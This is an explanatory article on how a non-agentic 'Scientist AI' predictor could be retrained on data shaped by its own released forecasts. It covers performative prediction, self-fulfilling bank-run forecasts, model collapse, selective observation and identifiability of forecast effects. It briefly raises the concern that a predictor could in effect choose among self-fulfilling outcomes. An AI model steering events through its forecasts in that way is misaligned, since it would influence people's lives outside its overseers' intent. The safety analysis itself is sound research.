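# Retraining a World Model on Events Its Own Predictions Influenced

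## A predictor that is consulted and then retrained

A Scientist AI would estimate how likely statements about the world are to be true and take no actions of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues proposed it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) as a safer alternative to AI agents, which plan and act in pursuit of goals. Scientists could consult it about their hypotheses, and developers could use it to check what a less trustworthy AI is about to do. Yoshua Bengio launched the organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build it, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026).

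Any such system goes out of date, and its developers will want to retrain it on newer data. By then, people will have acted on its answers, and those answers will have influenced some of the events in the newer data. Nobody can yet observe how much this matters, because no one has deployed a full Scientist AI, let alone retrained one. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, March 2026) described the work as still under way. Most of the evidence comes from other predictive systems, such as sales forecasts and medical risk scores, and applying it to a Scientist AI takes some care.

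### The Predictor and its target

The Predictor, written Q, is the part of the system that matters most for retraining. Given a context x and a statement y, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", it returns Q(y | x), an estimate of the probability that y is true in that context.

The names of the parts differ between papers. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues described a world model, which generates causal theories to explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions using those theories. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) uses the names Predictor and Explainer. The Explainer is a helper model that proposes intermediate statements worth considering, much as a proof sketch helps someone judge a conjecture. The Scaffold is the code around both, which sends queries to the Predictor and controls which answers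 leave the system.

Each training record has a source attached. Direct measurements and proven theorems go in as facts, and nearly everything else goes in as a report that someone made a claim. For example, if the Flat Earth Society made a claim about the Earth's motion in 2025, the training data would include the true statement that the Society made that claim in 2025. The Predictor has to estimate separately how probable the claim itself is.

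Training is meant to produce a posterior over causal theories. The prior, P₀, gives some weight to every causal theory the system can express, and less to theories that take longer to state (ten extra bits of description cut a theory's weight by a factor of 1,024). Given a fixed dataset, Dₙ, of n records, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's weight by the probability of those records under that theory, then rescales the weights to sum to one. The result is the posterior, Pₙ = P₀(· | Dₙ). The answer to a question is the average of the theories' answers, weighted by the posterior. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that only two theories about a bank have weight left after this update. The first has weight 0.75 and gives a 2 percent chance of a run this year, and the second has weight 0.25 and gives a 20 percent chance. The posterior answer is 0.75 × 0.02 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.065.

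The posterior can be wrong if the data are thin or the prior is poor. Bengio and colleagues call it honest in the narrow sense that it depends only on the prior, the class of theories and the data. If the prior and the theories are fixed, the target can change only when the dataset does, so the origin of the records deserves close attention.

Nobody can compute the average exactly for most questions of interest. Bengio and colleagues (2025) give the example of wet grass. It is fairly easy to work out how likely the grass is to be wet when it rains, but much harder to work out how likely it is to have rained when the grass is wet, because the calculation has to sum over every combination of other explanations, such as snow, sleet or a sprinkler. Thirty unstated yes-or-no variables allow about a billion combinations. The plan is therefore to train a neural network, the inference network, to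 approximate the answers. Most of the computation happens once, during training, and each answer afterwards takes little. Since the training objective has its only minimum at the posterior, more computation should bring Q closer to Pₙ, though in practice never all the way. On a query unlike those it trained on, the network relies on patterns it learned elsewhere, and some of those patterns may concern its own earlier answers.

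### Seeing an answer, setting it, releasing it

A forecast can be correlated with an event without causing it. Suppose a banking supervisor asks the Predictor how likely a run on a particular bank is, and publishes the answer, 0.9. An outsider who sees the figure should worry more about that bank even if no depositor reads it, because a competent forecaster rarely arrives at 0.9 without bad news about the bank's loans. The relevant probability is P(run | forecast = 0.9), the chance of a run among banks that received that forecast.

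Now suppose somebody sets the published forecast to 0.9 without looking at the bank's books. The forecast is then no longer evidence about the loans, so if it still changes the chance of a run, it does so because people read it. We write this probability of a run as P(run | do(forecast = 0.9)), where do(·) means that someone set the variable from outside (an intervention). If nobody read the forecasts, P(run | forecast = 0.9) could be very high while P(run | do(forecast = 0.9)) stayed at the ordinary rate for banks.

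Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor to treat its released answers as interventions. Adding do(·) to a query may change its estimates about the future but must not change its estimates about the past, since publishing an answer cannot alter what has already happened. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the training question as how probable the event would be if the system were to answer q, granted that it might answer something else. They add that getting such questions right remains an open problem. One difficulty is that a dataset that predates deployment contains no cases of this system's answers reaching anybody. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging toy cases in which a prediction affects its target and adding the results to the data.

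An answer can have effects of this kind, such as frightening a depositor, only if the system releases it. Bengio and colleagues therefore write Q for what the Predictor computes and Q̃ for what the Scaffold releases. The two can differ, and Q̃ takes the value "noprediction" when the Scaffold releases nothing for a query. Withholding an answer can sometimes do harm, but the 2026 safety analysis assumes a setting in which it is the cautious choice.

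### Five steps from one Predictor to the next

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the standard formulation of machine learning assumes a model's predictions cannot alter the process that generates the data. They study performative prediction, in which releasing a forecast may change the distribution of what it forecasts. If the forecaster is then retrained, this change affects the forecaster itself in five steps.

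1. Developers train a Predictor on a dataset Dₙ. Every record in it predates deployment, so none of the system's answers can have touched any of them.
2. The Scaffold releases answers. The supervisor, say, publishes a probability of a run for each of several hundred banks.
3. People act on what they read. Some depositors move their savings, and some bank managers start to raise cash.
4. The outcomes go on record: for each bank, a run or no run.
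5. Developers add the new records to the old ones and begin another training run on the enlarged dataset, Dₙ′. A new Predictor comes out of it, and the supervisor goes back to step 2.

A training run is one complete training of a Predictor on one fixed dataset, so the Predictor's answers cannot change its training data during the run. Bengio and colleagues let the consequences of released answers enter only at step 5, as ordinary records in a later dataset. They also require consequence invariance, which means that training must never favour a Predictor because of what its released answers cause.

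Step 5 is a normal use of the system. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues described a cycle in which researchers might work with a Scientist AI: data lead to competing theories, the theories lead to experiments, and people carry out the experiments and add the results to the data. A Scientist AI that never saw new data would be of limited use to a scientist. Its Predictor keeps no memory between queries, so the effects of its earlier answers can reach it only through a later dataset, unless a user includes that history in the question.

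The same loop already occurs in more ordinary settings. *When Prediction Shapes the Future* (Xie, Zhang and Cheung, 2026) formalizes it in three steps: a model turns past data into a forecast, a policy turns the forecast into an action, and the outcome under that action enters the record. In the paper's inventory example, a model predicts that an item will sell out, the shop restocks early, and recorded sales stay flat. Steady demand would have produced the same sales record. A log of the shop's actions would help, but it still wouldn't show what sales would have been if the shop had done nothing.

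The world also changes for reasons unrelated to the model's predictions. If interest rates rise or a rival bank fails, depositors become more nervous whatever the supervisor publishes. Lee and Zrnic (2026) argue in *Partially Performative Prediction* that in practice a shift in the data is rarely due entirely to the model or entirely to outside causes. A developer comparing Dₙ with the records added since will usually see the effects of both.

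### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Bank runs make a convenient example because the fear of a run is itself a reason to withdraw money. Let q be the published probability of a run on a particular bank. Once depositors have read it, let the true probability be

f(q) = 0.05 + 0.9(3q² − 2q³).

The curve is invented for illustration and isn't based on bank data. The chance of a run is 5 percent when the published forecast is 0 and 95 percent when it is 1. The expression 3q² − 2q³ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shape, so a small change in the forecast affects the chance of a run most when the forecast is near one half.

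| Published forecast q | True probability of a run, f(q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 |
| 0.059 | 0.059 |
| 0.2 | 0.144 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.856 |
| 0.941 | 0.941 |
| 1 | 0.950 |

Most forecasts on this curve spoil themselves a little. If the supervisor publishes 0.2, the true chance is 0.144, and the forecast was too high. If the supervisor publishes 0.8, the true chance is 0.856, and the forecast was too low. A forecast is self-consistent, or a fixed point, when it is still correct after the effect of releasing it, that is, when f(q) = q. Rearranging that equation gives

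(q − 0.5)(1.8q² − 1.8q + 0.1) = 0,

which has the solutions 0.5 and 0.5 ± 0.441. The self-consistent predictions are therefore about 0.059, exactly 0.5 and about 0.941.

Bengio and colleagues state a matching condition for the answers that a Scaffold releases: q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)). The released number should be one that the Predictor would still give after accounting for its release, just as a price forecast should account for how the market will react to it. This condition compares q with the Predictor's estimate, not with the truth, f. A Predictor that is mistaken about how depositors react could therefore find a number that satisfies the condition but is wrong.

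The number of such points depends on how people react. If f is continuous, there is at least one, because f(0) is at least 0 and f(1) is at most 1, so the curve must meet the line f(q) = q somewhere. *Soziale Grundlagen der Informatik*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, notes that Herbert Simon gave an early argument that such points exist. If f jumps, there may be none. For example, the authorities might rescue the bank whenever the forecast is at least 0.5, which cuts the chance of a run to 0.1, and otherwise do nothing, which leaves it at 0.6. Then any forecast of at least 0.5 is too high and any lower forecast is too low.

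On the invented curve, each of the three self-consistent forecasts would be correct if published, even though all three are for the same bank with the same loans. Each is self-fulfilling in the sense that publishing it makes the probability of a run equal to the forecast. This is true even of the low forecast of 0.059, because calm depositors leave their money in the bank, although in everyday speech the phrase suggests a prophecy of disaster. The phrase comes from sociology, and Fornasiere and colleagues cite Robert Merton's 1948 essay "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy". One bank's outcome cannot confirm or refute any of the three forecasts, which can only be checked against the frequency of runs across many such banks. If a forecast of 0.941 were published for each of a hundred such banks, about 94 would suffer a run.

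Both 0.059 and 0.941 would be correct if published, so accuracy alone can't determine which one the supervisor should publish, and the choice would matter a great deal to the depositors. Bengio and colleagues worried in 2025 that when several predictions would each come true if made, even a purely predictive system might in effect be free to choose among them.

The curve covers only published forecasts, so it does not give the chance of a run when the supervisor publishes nothing. The value f(0) = 0.05 is the chance of a run after the supervisor announces that there is no risk.

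If the supervisor publishes a forecast of 0.8 for a hundred banks of this sort, about 86 of them suffer runs, and a hundred accurate records go into the next dataset. Had the supervisor published 0.059 for the same banks, about six would have suffered runs. Someone who saw only the 86 runs might conclude that the banks were unsound. Someone who also saw the forecasts might conclude either that the Predictor is good at spotting unsound banks or that depositors read the forecasts and withdrew their money. The records fit all three explanations, so the next Predictor might learn from them about banks or about the effect of its own forecasts. The difference matters because a Predictor that merely adopted the observed rate would forecast 0.856 next time and move towards 0.941 in later rounds.

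## Three ways a prediction can change later training data

The 86 bank runs entered the next dataset because depositors read a forecast and withdrew their money. A released answer can also affect a dataset without changing anything at a bank. The supervisor's published forecast may become training text. Or the supervisor may inspect only banks with high forecasts, so hidden losses come to light only at those banks. Researchers call all three feedback loops, but a remedy for one may not work for another.

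### What counts as outcome feedback

Outcome feedback on a statement y requires, first, that the Scaffold releases an answer q and someone outside the system sees it. Second, the release must change the probability of y, so that

P(y | x, do(Q̃ = q)) ≠ P(y | x, do(Q̃ = noprediction)).

Third, a later training run must use a record of whether y came true. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) includes the same condition. In its example, a lender charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk, which makes default more likely. This becomes a loop only if the lender reuses the outcome, for instance to retrain the model.

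The second condition concerns probabilities because nobody can check whether the prediction changed the outcome for a single bank. Suppose that 30 of the hundred banks would have had runs if the supervisor had published nothing. Publishing 0.8 raised the number to 86, but no record shows which 30 would have had runs anyway. All hundred records therefore count as affected, including those of the 14 banks that had no run.

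The other two routes don't require the second condition, and one release can affect later data through all three. In text reuse, the answer, or text that repeats it, enters a later dataset. In selective observation, the answer affects whether anyone records y, even if the probability of y stays the same.

### Text reuse and model collapse

Most research on text reuse concerns language models, which produce the same kind of material they learn from. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defined model collapse as a degenerative process in which one generation's output pollutes the next generation's training set. Rare items disappear first. Suppose an expression makes up one in a thousand items in the original data, and each new model trains only on a thousand items sampled from the previous one. The chance that the first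 sample misses the expression is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. If each model fits its sample exactly, an expression that drops out can never return, and eventually only one item is left.

Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a standard text collection. Each model then generated an artificial dataset of the same size to train the next one. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28 when later generations trained on none of the original text. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, performance fell only slightly, although these models made ten passes over the data instead of five.

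Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, studied what happens when the old data is kept. They trained small language models from scratch on a collection of simple children's stories. After each round they sampled a new dataset from the latest model, and either replaced the old data with it or added it to the old data. For a 9-million-parameter version of GPT-2, the test loss (lower is better) rose from 1.82 in round one to 2.39 in round four with replacement, but fell to 1.74 with accumulation. Accumulation also gives later models more data to train on, but quantity alone doesn't explain the result. When the researchers made the fully synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated one, the loss still rose to 2.18. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the original stories, so the fixed original source that protected the later models did not have to be written by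 people.

They also proved a version of this result for linear regression. Let c be the expected error of the first model. With replacement, every round adds fresh noise of the same size, and the error after n rounds is cn. With accumulation, batch i makes up only 1/i of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds only c/i² to the squared error. The total is

c(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²),

which never exceeds cπ²/6, or about 1.64c. After ten rounds the error is 10c with replacement and 1.55c with accumulation. Image models did less well in the experiments. Their error kept rising slowly even with accumulation, and details such as glasses became rarer in the faces they generated.

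Some of the later disagreement is about how to define model collapse. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) read 28 papers for *Position* and found eight definitions. One counts any rise in error as collapse, while another requires the error to grow without limit. They point out that perplexity in the OPT-125m experiment levelled off at 12.5 to 50 percent above the first model's, which is a collapse under the first definition but not the second. They still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

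The results from 2026 also seem to conflict. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, conclude that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse and that larger models are more prone to it. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1 percent synthetic data can stop a model from improving. But Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves that a modest supply of real text is enough to stabilise the retraining loop. If each round's training data are 10 percent fresh real text and 90 percent output from the latest model, the gap between the model and the real distribution shrinks by a tenth every round and halves in about seven rounds. If developers instead add text in those proportions to a pool and never discard any, old errors stay in the pool. The gap then shrinks roughly as t^(−0.1), where t is the number of rounds,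 so each halving requires the total number of rounds to grow about a thousandfold.

Hardt assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, which removes the sampling error that drives the model collapse Shumailov and colleagues describe. Under these assumptions, a model trained only on its own output doesn't change. The pessimistic results mostly concern finite samples or whether adding data keeps improving the model, so they are compatible with Hardt's.

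How much of this applies to a Scientist AI depends on how its developers store text. If they record the supervisor's report as a claim with its source attached, as Bengio and colleagues propose, the number adds no evidence about the bank's loans, because the Predictor computed it from data the developers already had. If the source gets lost, the next Predictor could treat the number as new evidence. Bengio and colleagues state what the labelling must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Developers would also have to label other systems' text, because models train on one another's output as well as their own (*When and How Human Curation Backfires*, 2026).

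### Patrols and recorded crime

Selective observation can mislead a model even when every record is accurate and the predictions have changed only where people look. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) showed this in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, using a model of software that directs police patrols.

The model has one officer and two areas, A and B. An urn holds balls of two colours, which stand for the crimes on record in each area. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. Patrols don't deter crime. In the paper's example, the officer finds a crime on 10 percent of visits to A and 11 percent of visits to B, so patrols in proportion to crime would go to B on 11/21 of days, or 52.4 percent.

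If a share s of patrols goes to B, then B's share of new crime records is 0.11s / (0.11s + 0.10(1 − s)).

| Share of patrols in B | Share of new records from B |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 60% | 62.3% |
| 75% | 76.7% |
| 90% | 90.8% |
| 99% | 99.1% |

The values in the second column are always a little higher than those in the first, so new records keep raising B's share, and in the long run the officer goes only to B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the share settles at a random level that depends on the starting balls and the early draws. With one ball of each colour at the start, every level is equally likely.

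Ensign and colleagues then ran the model with estimates of drug crime in the two Oakland districts with the most recorded incidents. Based on the estimated rates, 56.7 percent of patrols would have gone to the first district, but the simulation ended up sending all of them there. Adding resident-reported crimes with equal weight reduced the error but did not remove it.

Much of the trouble arises because the urn counts crimes but not visits. Dividing discoveries by visits would give rates close to 10 and 11 percent, given enough visits to each area. Ensign and colleagues propose a remedy with a similar effect. If the officer spends 90 percent of days in A, the software discards 90 percent of the crimes found in A and 10 percent of those found in B. In their simulations, the shares then settled near the correct values. The correction assumes that officers discover crime at its true rate wherever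 they go, and it does not work for an area that nobody visits.

If the supervisor publishes a forecast for every bank, the records contain no banks without a forecast to compare against. Neither a count of visits nor any reweighting can then show how depositors would have behaved without one.

### How a published taxonomy divides the same ground

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works on predictions that influence their targets. It lists six kinds of feedback loop, following Pagan and colleagues, who classify loops by which part of a decision system the decision affects.

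| Kind of loop | What the decision changes | Nearest route here |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The result, before anyone records it | Outcome feedback |
| ML model | Which cases join the training data | Selective observation |
| Sampling | Who comes forward to be assessed | Selective observation |
| Individual | A person's actual traits or opinions | Outcome feedback, if a later recorded outcome depends on them |
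| Feature | A measurement, such as a credit score | Outcome feedback, if the measurement is what the query asks about |
| Adversarial | How people act to get a better decision | Any of the three |

The first two rows match well. The sampling row involves an extra step, because people choose whether to stay in the sample. Pagan and colleagues simulated a recommendation service whose users left when it showed them nothing that interested them. One group started with 504 of the 1,000 users and shrank to 89, which left the service with little data about the kind of people who had left.

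The individual and feature rows fit less well because the taxonomy assumes a system with fixed inputs and one fixed target, such as a lender's model that takes in a credit score and predicts default. A Scientist AI's inputs and targets can change with each query. "This applicant's score is above 700" can be context in one query and the statement being evaluated in the next, so whether a changed score counts as a changed outcome depends on the query. The adversarial row describes people's motives, which they can act on through any route.

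The scheme has no separate row for text reuse because it covers decisions about people, such as loans and college admissions. The systems used for these decisions learn from records of people, not from their own published output.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a newspaper reports that a Scientist AI puts the chance of a bank run at 80 percent, and developers later add the article to the training data. For questions about the bank, the article is text reuse. If readers empty their accounts after reading it, the run is outcome feedback and has its own record. The article can also be an outcome. If someone asks the Predictor how likely the newspaper was to write about the bank, the article is outcome feedback, because the forecast changed that probability. The definition above refers to a particular y because the same record can be text reuse for one statement and outcome feedback for another.

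Repetition makes the newspaper case worse, since ten articles quoting one forecast can look like ten sources. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tested language models on this problem. In each of three rounds, the model received one AI-derived report and up to three simulated people repeating such reports without new evidence. Training models to consider where reports came from reduced three measures of error by an average of 65 to 77 percent for Qwen models and 79 to 91 percent for Phi models. The people were simulated and the loop ran through the models' inputs, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about retraining. The problem is harder in health records. According to *Ontology-Aware Design Patterns for Clinical AI Systems* (2026), once a clinician accepts an AI suggestion, nobody can tell the entry from one the clinician made unaided. Accepting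 the suggestion doesn't change the patient's illness, so for questions about the illness, the entry is reused AI text recorded as the clinician's own.

When scientists run an experiment only because the Scientist AI proposed it, that is selective observation. The proposal affects whether anyone finds out that a compound kills a bacterium, and this can distort the data even though the proposal has no effect on the compound itself. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 compounds work, and the Scientist AI proposes the 50 it rates most promising, of which 20 succeed. The new records show a success rate of 40 percent, while the rate among the 950 untested compounds is about 3 percent. A Predictor that has the information that made the 50 look promising can correct for this, but one without it will greatly overestimate the success rate of the rest. The same proposal produces outcome feedback for a statement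 such as "someone will test this compound by June".

A warning that prevents the harm it predicted is also outcome feedback, even though it makes the forecast look wrong. Fybish and Susnjak call such loops self-negating and give the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon return and follows up with those at high risk. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help.

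Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that a hundred such patients each have a 40 percent chance of returning without a follow-up call and a 20 percent chance with one. The hospital calls them all and records about 20 returns. A new Predictor trained on those records, with no information about the calls, estimates a 20 percent risk for similar patients. If the hospital calls only patients whose estimated risk is above 30 percent, it stops calling these patients, and about 40 of the next hundred return.

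## How an inference network learns that outcomes follow its answers

The hospital's new Predictor underestimated patients' risk because the records left out the follow-up calls. Adding the calls and the old risk scores to the records would help, but the new Predictor would still have to infer why patients with high scores so rarely came back. The calls may have kept them well, or the old scores may have been too high. If the hospital called every high-risk patient, the records fit both explanations, and a neural network may learn either.

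### Before and after the first release

The first dataset predates every released answer. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 definitions require this by allowing only causal theories in which a Predictor's released answers never cause, directly or indirectly, a record in its training dataset.

How such a Predictor treats its own influence depends on how it generalises. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn et al., 2023) makes this point about language models trained on historical data. The model's predictions never influenced that data, so training doesn't teach it to take such influence into account. Training doesn't teach it to ignore the influence either, because the data contain no case in which its prediction should have influenced the world and didn't. Historical text includes people reasoning about how others will react to a forecast, as central bankers do before they publish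 one. A Predictor might or might not extend that pattern to its own answers, and its accuracy on the first dataset won't show which.

Hubinger and colleagues note in a footnote that a model's training data can contain something close to self-reference if a close predecessor of the model has influenced the data. This is normally the case after retraining. The second Predictor learns about the effects of the first one's answers rather than its own, which nobody has seen yet. But the two will answer many questions alike, and people will probably react to the new version much as they did to the old one.

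Recorded answers will correlate with outcomes even if they have no effect on them. Suppose the banking supervisor publishes a forecast of 0.8 for each of 500 fragile banks and 0.05 for each of 500 sound ones, and that 400 of the fragile banks and 25 of the sound ones suffer runs. Runs are then 16 times as common among banks with the high forecast. Any reasonable network will find this correlation, but interpreting it correctly is difficult.

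### Recorded answers and missing answers

The error a network makes depends on whether the old answer appears in the record beside the outcome. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, compare the two cases in a linear model. In a simplified version, let b be the outcome to expect for a case if the forecast had no effect, let ŷ be the published forecast, and let α be the strength of the forecast's effect. The average outcome is

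y = b + αŷ.

Suppose the old forecaster always publishes ŷ = b, and α is 0.5. Every outcome in the data then averages 1.5b.

If the forecast is missing from the records, a learner trained only on b and the outcome learns to predict 1.5b. For a case with b = 2 it predicts 3, which is correct as long as the old forecaster stays in use. The learner includes the forecast's effect in its estimate for the case itself, as the hospital's Predictor did.

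If the forecast is recorded, the learner has two inputs, b and ŷ, that are always equal. Any rule ub + vŷ with u + v = 1.5 therefore fits perfectly. The true rule has u = 1 and v = 0.5, but it fits the data no better than the others. In the simulation by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the learner ended up with u = 0 and v = 1.5, which attributes the entire outcome to the forecast.

Both learners fail when a new forecaster takes over. Suppose it publishes 0 for the case with b = 2.

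| | Predicted outcome | True outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner without the old forecasts | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Learner with the old forecasts | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Here the learner with more information does worse. In general, its error is |b − ŷ|, while the other learner's is α|b − ŷ|. The first error doesn't depend on α, so it is just as large when the forecasts affected nobody. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observed this in a simulation that took people's characteristics from US census data and generated their incomes from the linear rule. The simulation used 200,000 training records, so a shortage of data is unlikely to explain the failure.

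Leaving the forecasts out does not solve the problem, however, because a learner trained without them makes larger errors under a new forecaster. Its squared error rises by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new forecasts, which is zero only if forecasts have no effect or the two forecasters agree. *Performative Prediction* likewise treats recorded predictions as necessary for working out their effects. A flexible network can also often recompute an omitted forecast from the facts the old forecaster used.

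A Scientist AI's dataset could contain both cases. One record might show that the supervisor published 0.8 for a bank in March and that depositors ran on the bank in April. Another might include only the run.

### Two worlds with the same 500 records

The 500 fragile banks all received the forecast 0.8, all the forecasts are on record, and 400 of the banks suffered runs. In World A, the banks were so weak that 80 percent would have had runs even without the forecast. In World B, only 30 percent would have had runs without it, and the other runs happened because the forecast frightened depositors.

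| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Banks with a published forecast of 0.8 | 500 | 500 |
| Runs on record | 400 | 400 |
| Chance of a run if the supervisor publishes 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Chance of a run if the supervisor publishes nothing | 80% | 30% |
| Extra runs due to the forecasts | 0 | 250 |

The records are identical in the two worlds, so no learner can use them to distinguish the worlds. Any particular list of 400 runs and 100 survivals has probability 0.8⁴⁰⁰ × 0.2¹⁰⁰ in both. Neither a larger network nor another 500,000 banks with the same forecast would help. Checking the forecasts against the outcomes doesn't help either, because 0.8 was correct in both worlds. But the supervisor needs to know which world this is, because in World B publishing the forecasts caused 250 runs.

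The records are compatible with any rate of runs without a forecast, from 0 to 100 percent, so A and B are not the only candidates. Perhaps 95 percent of these banks would have had runs without a forecast, and the published warning prompted some managers to raise cash in time.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a published forecast affects the outcome but is a fixed function of facts the learner also has, the data cannot determine the effect without further assumptions. The true rule for outcomes has the bank's condition and the published forecast as inputs. Replacing the forecast with the formula that computes it from the bank's condition gives a second rule, which depends only on the bank's condition and still fits every record. Statisticians call this problem a lack of overlap, which here means that no two banks in the same condition received different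 forecasts.

Records from before deployment, which the enlarged dataset keeps, can shift the odds between World A and World B without settling which is true. If 30 percent of similarly fragile banks suffered runs in those years, World B looks more likely. But interest rates may have risen since then, or the government may have cut deposit insurance, and either could have raised the rate of runs to 80 percent without any forecast. Bengio and colleagues require the Predictor's theories to use the same causal mechanisms for the future as for the past, so the Predictor can carry over what it has learned about how depositors behave. But circumstances may still have changed.

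### When the records can reveal the effect

The proof assumes that the bank's condition fully determines the forecast and that the learner knows nothing about the form of the forecast's effect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues describe three situations in which one of these assumptions fails and the effect becomes identifiable, meaning that enough data would determine it.

The simplest is chance variation in the published forecasts. Some organisations add random noise to their outputs to protect privacy. If the supervisor did this, banks with identical books would receive different forecasts, and any systematic difference in their run rates would be due to the forecasts. Even a small amount of noise was enough in the simulations. But the data only show how depositors react to forecasts that the old forecaster had some chance of publishing for that kind of bank. If the noise around a forecast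 of 0.8 is at most 0.05, we can learn how depositors react to forecasts between 0.75 and 0.85, but little about how they would react to 0.2.

Adding noise to a Scientist AI's numerical forecasts never produces the value "noprediction". The AI can learn what happens without a forecast only from cases where none was given, which is the argument for withholding some answers at random.

Chance can also enter through a partly random decision that follows the forecast, or through an imprecise measurement that the forecaster uses. For example, two equally able students can get different test scores by luck, and therefore different predictions. Using this variation requires some outside knowledge, such as how imprecise the test is.

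Identification is also possible if the forecasts follow a more complicated pattern than the direct effect of the facts behind them. Suppose the true rule is y = x + 0.5ŷ, where x measures how bad a bank's loans are, and the forecaster publishes ŷ = x² + x. The outcomes then average

y = 1.5x + 0.5x².

A learner correctly restricted to a linear direct effect of x has to attribute the x² term to the forecast. That gives the forecast a weight of 0.5 and leaves 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 for x, which is correct. In simulations with small neural networks, the old forecasts became useful once the forecaster's network had more than three hidden units, the number in the network that generated the direct effect.

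All of this depends on knowing that bad loans have no curved effect of their own. A retrained Predictor will usually be at least as flexible as its predecessor, so it could represent the old forecasts, including their curves, as a direct effect of the bank's condition. The proof would then no longer apply. The Scientist AI's preference for short theories might recover part of the benefit. If run rates bend exactly where the old forecasts did, a theory that depositors react to forecasts is shorter than one that describes every bend again as a fact about banks. This is conjecture, and the simulations did not include such a prior.

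Rounding offers a third way to separate the two effects. If the supervisor publishes forecasts to the nearest tenth, two nearly identical banks at 0.749 and 0.751 get published forecasts of 0.7 and 0.8. A jump in run rates at that boundary measures the effect of the higher forecast. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design, and it assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the boundary. Extending the result to banks far from the boundary also requires assuming that a given forecast adds the same amount to every bank's risk. That is doubtful, since a warning probably does more damage to a weak bank than to a strong one.

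In the census simulations, each of these conditions let the learner with recorded forecasts match a model trained directly on data from the new forecaster. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues generated the outcomes from equations that satisfied their assumptions, so the result shows that ordinary training can find the effect when the conditions hold, but not how often they hold. The error also grew as the new forecaster differed more from the old one, and they recommend changing a deployed model in small steps.

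The analysis also assumes that one case's forecast has no effect on another case, that forecasts leave the input facts unchanged, and that only the forecast's number influences the outcome. Bank runs may violate all three assumptions. Panic spreads from one bank to the next, and a bank that receives a bad forecast may raise cash, which changes its condition before the next forecast. A Scientist AI could also release an explanation with its probability, and depositors might react more to the explanation than to the number.

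### What an exact posterior and a trained network do with the same records

An exact Bayesian learner would remain uncertain between the two worlds. Suppose its prior gives World A and World B equal weight. Since the 500 records are equally probable under both, Bayes' rule leaves the weights at one half each. The probability of a run if the supervisor publishes 0.8 is 0.8 in either world. If the supervisor publishes nothing, it is

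0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55.

The answer would still be 0.55 after half a million more banks with the same forecast. If the prior had given World A a weight of 0.9, the answer would have been 0.75. On this question the posterior is the same as the prior, though the answer at least reflects the learner's ignorance.

A neural network trained in the usual way need not stay uncertain. Bengio and colleagues warned in 2025 that when several explanations fit the data equally well, standard training objectives don't favor spreading belief among them over relying on one. The linear learner that attributed the whole outcome to forecasts relied on one explanation in this way. Two networks trained on the 500 banks could be equally accurate on the training data, yet one might answer 0.8 for a bank without a forecast and the other 0.3.

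Networks may rely on the recorded forecast because the old Predictor has already condensed a bank's accounts into one number, and a network can predict bank runs well by copying it. Bengio and colleagues describe a related bias in their own design. If a theory requires a lot of computation, the network approximates it badly and tends to underestimate how well the theory explains the data, so it gives the theory less weight. A theory in which bank runs occur at the published rate requires almost no computation, so it would largely avoid this penalty. It is unknown whether a large network would behave this way.

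Copying works if a user only mentions that the supervisor's forecast for a fragile bank was 0.8, since 0.8 is the right answer in both worlds. It can fail when someone sets the forecast from outside. If an official overrides the forecast for a fragile bank and publishes 0.2, a network that copies would put the chance of a run at 0.2, but in World A the chance is still 0.8.

The Scientist AI's training objective is meant to prevent this, because its only minimum is at the posterior. A network that answered 0.8 or 0.3 for a bank without a forecast would be penalized for not answering 0.55. In practice, training may not cover some of the theories the network should average over. Bengio and colleagues compare the search for theories to mapping the world's mountains with poor eyesight and only an altimeter, which may leave unvisited peaks off the map. If training never covered a theory in which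 depositors react to forecasts, the network would answer as if World A were certain. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that a Predictor with finite training can be overconfident on rare queries. Queries about unreleased answers may well be rare in a system that releases nearly all its answers.

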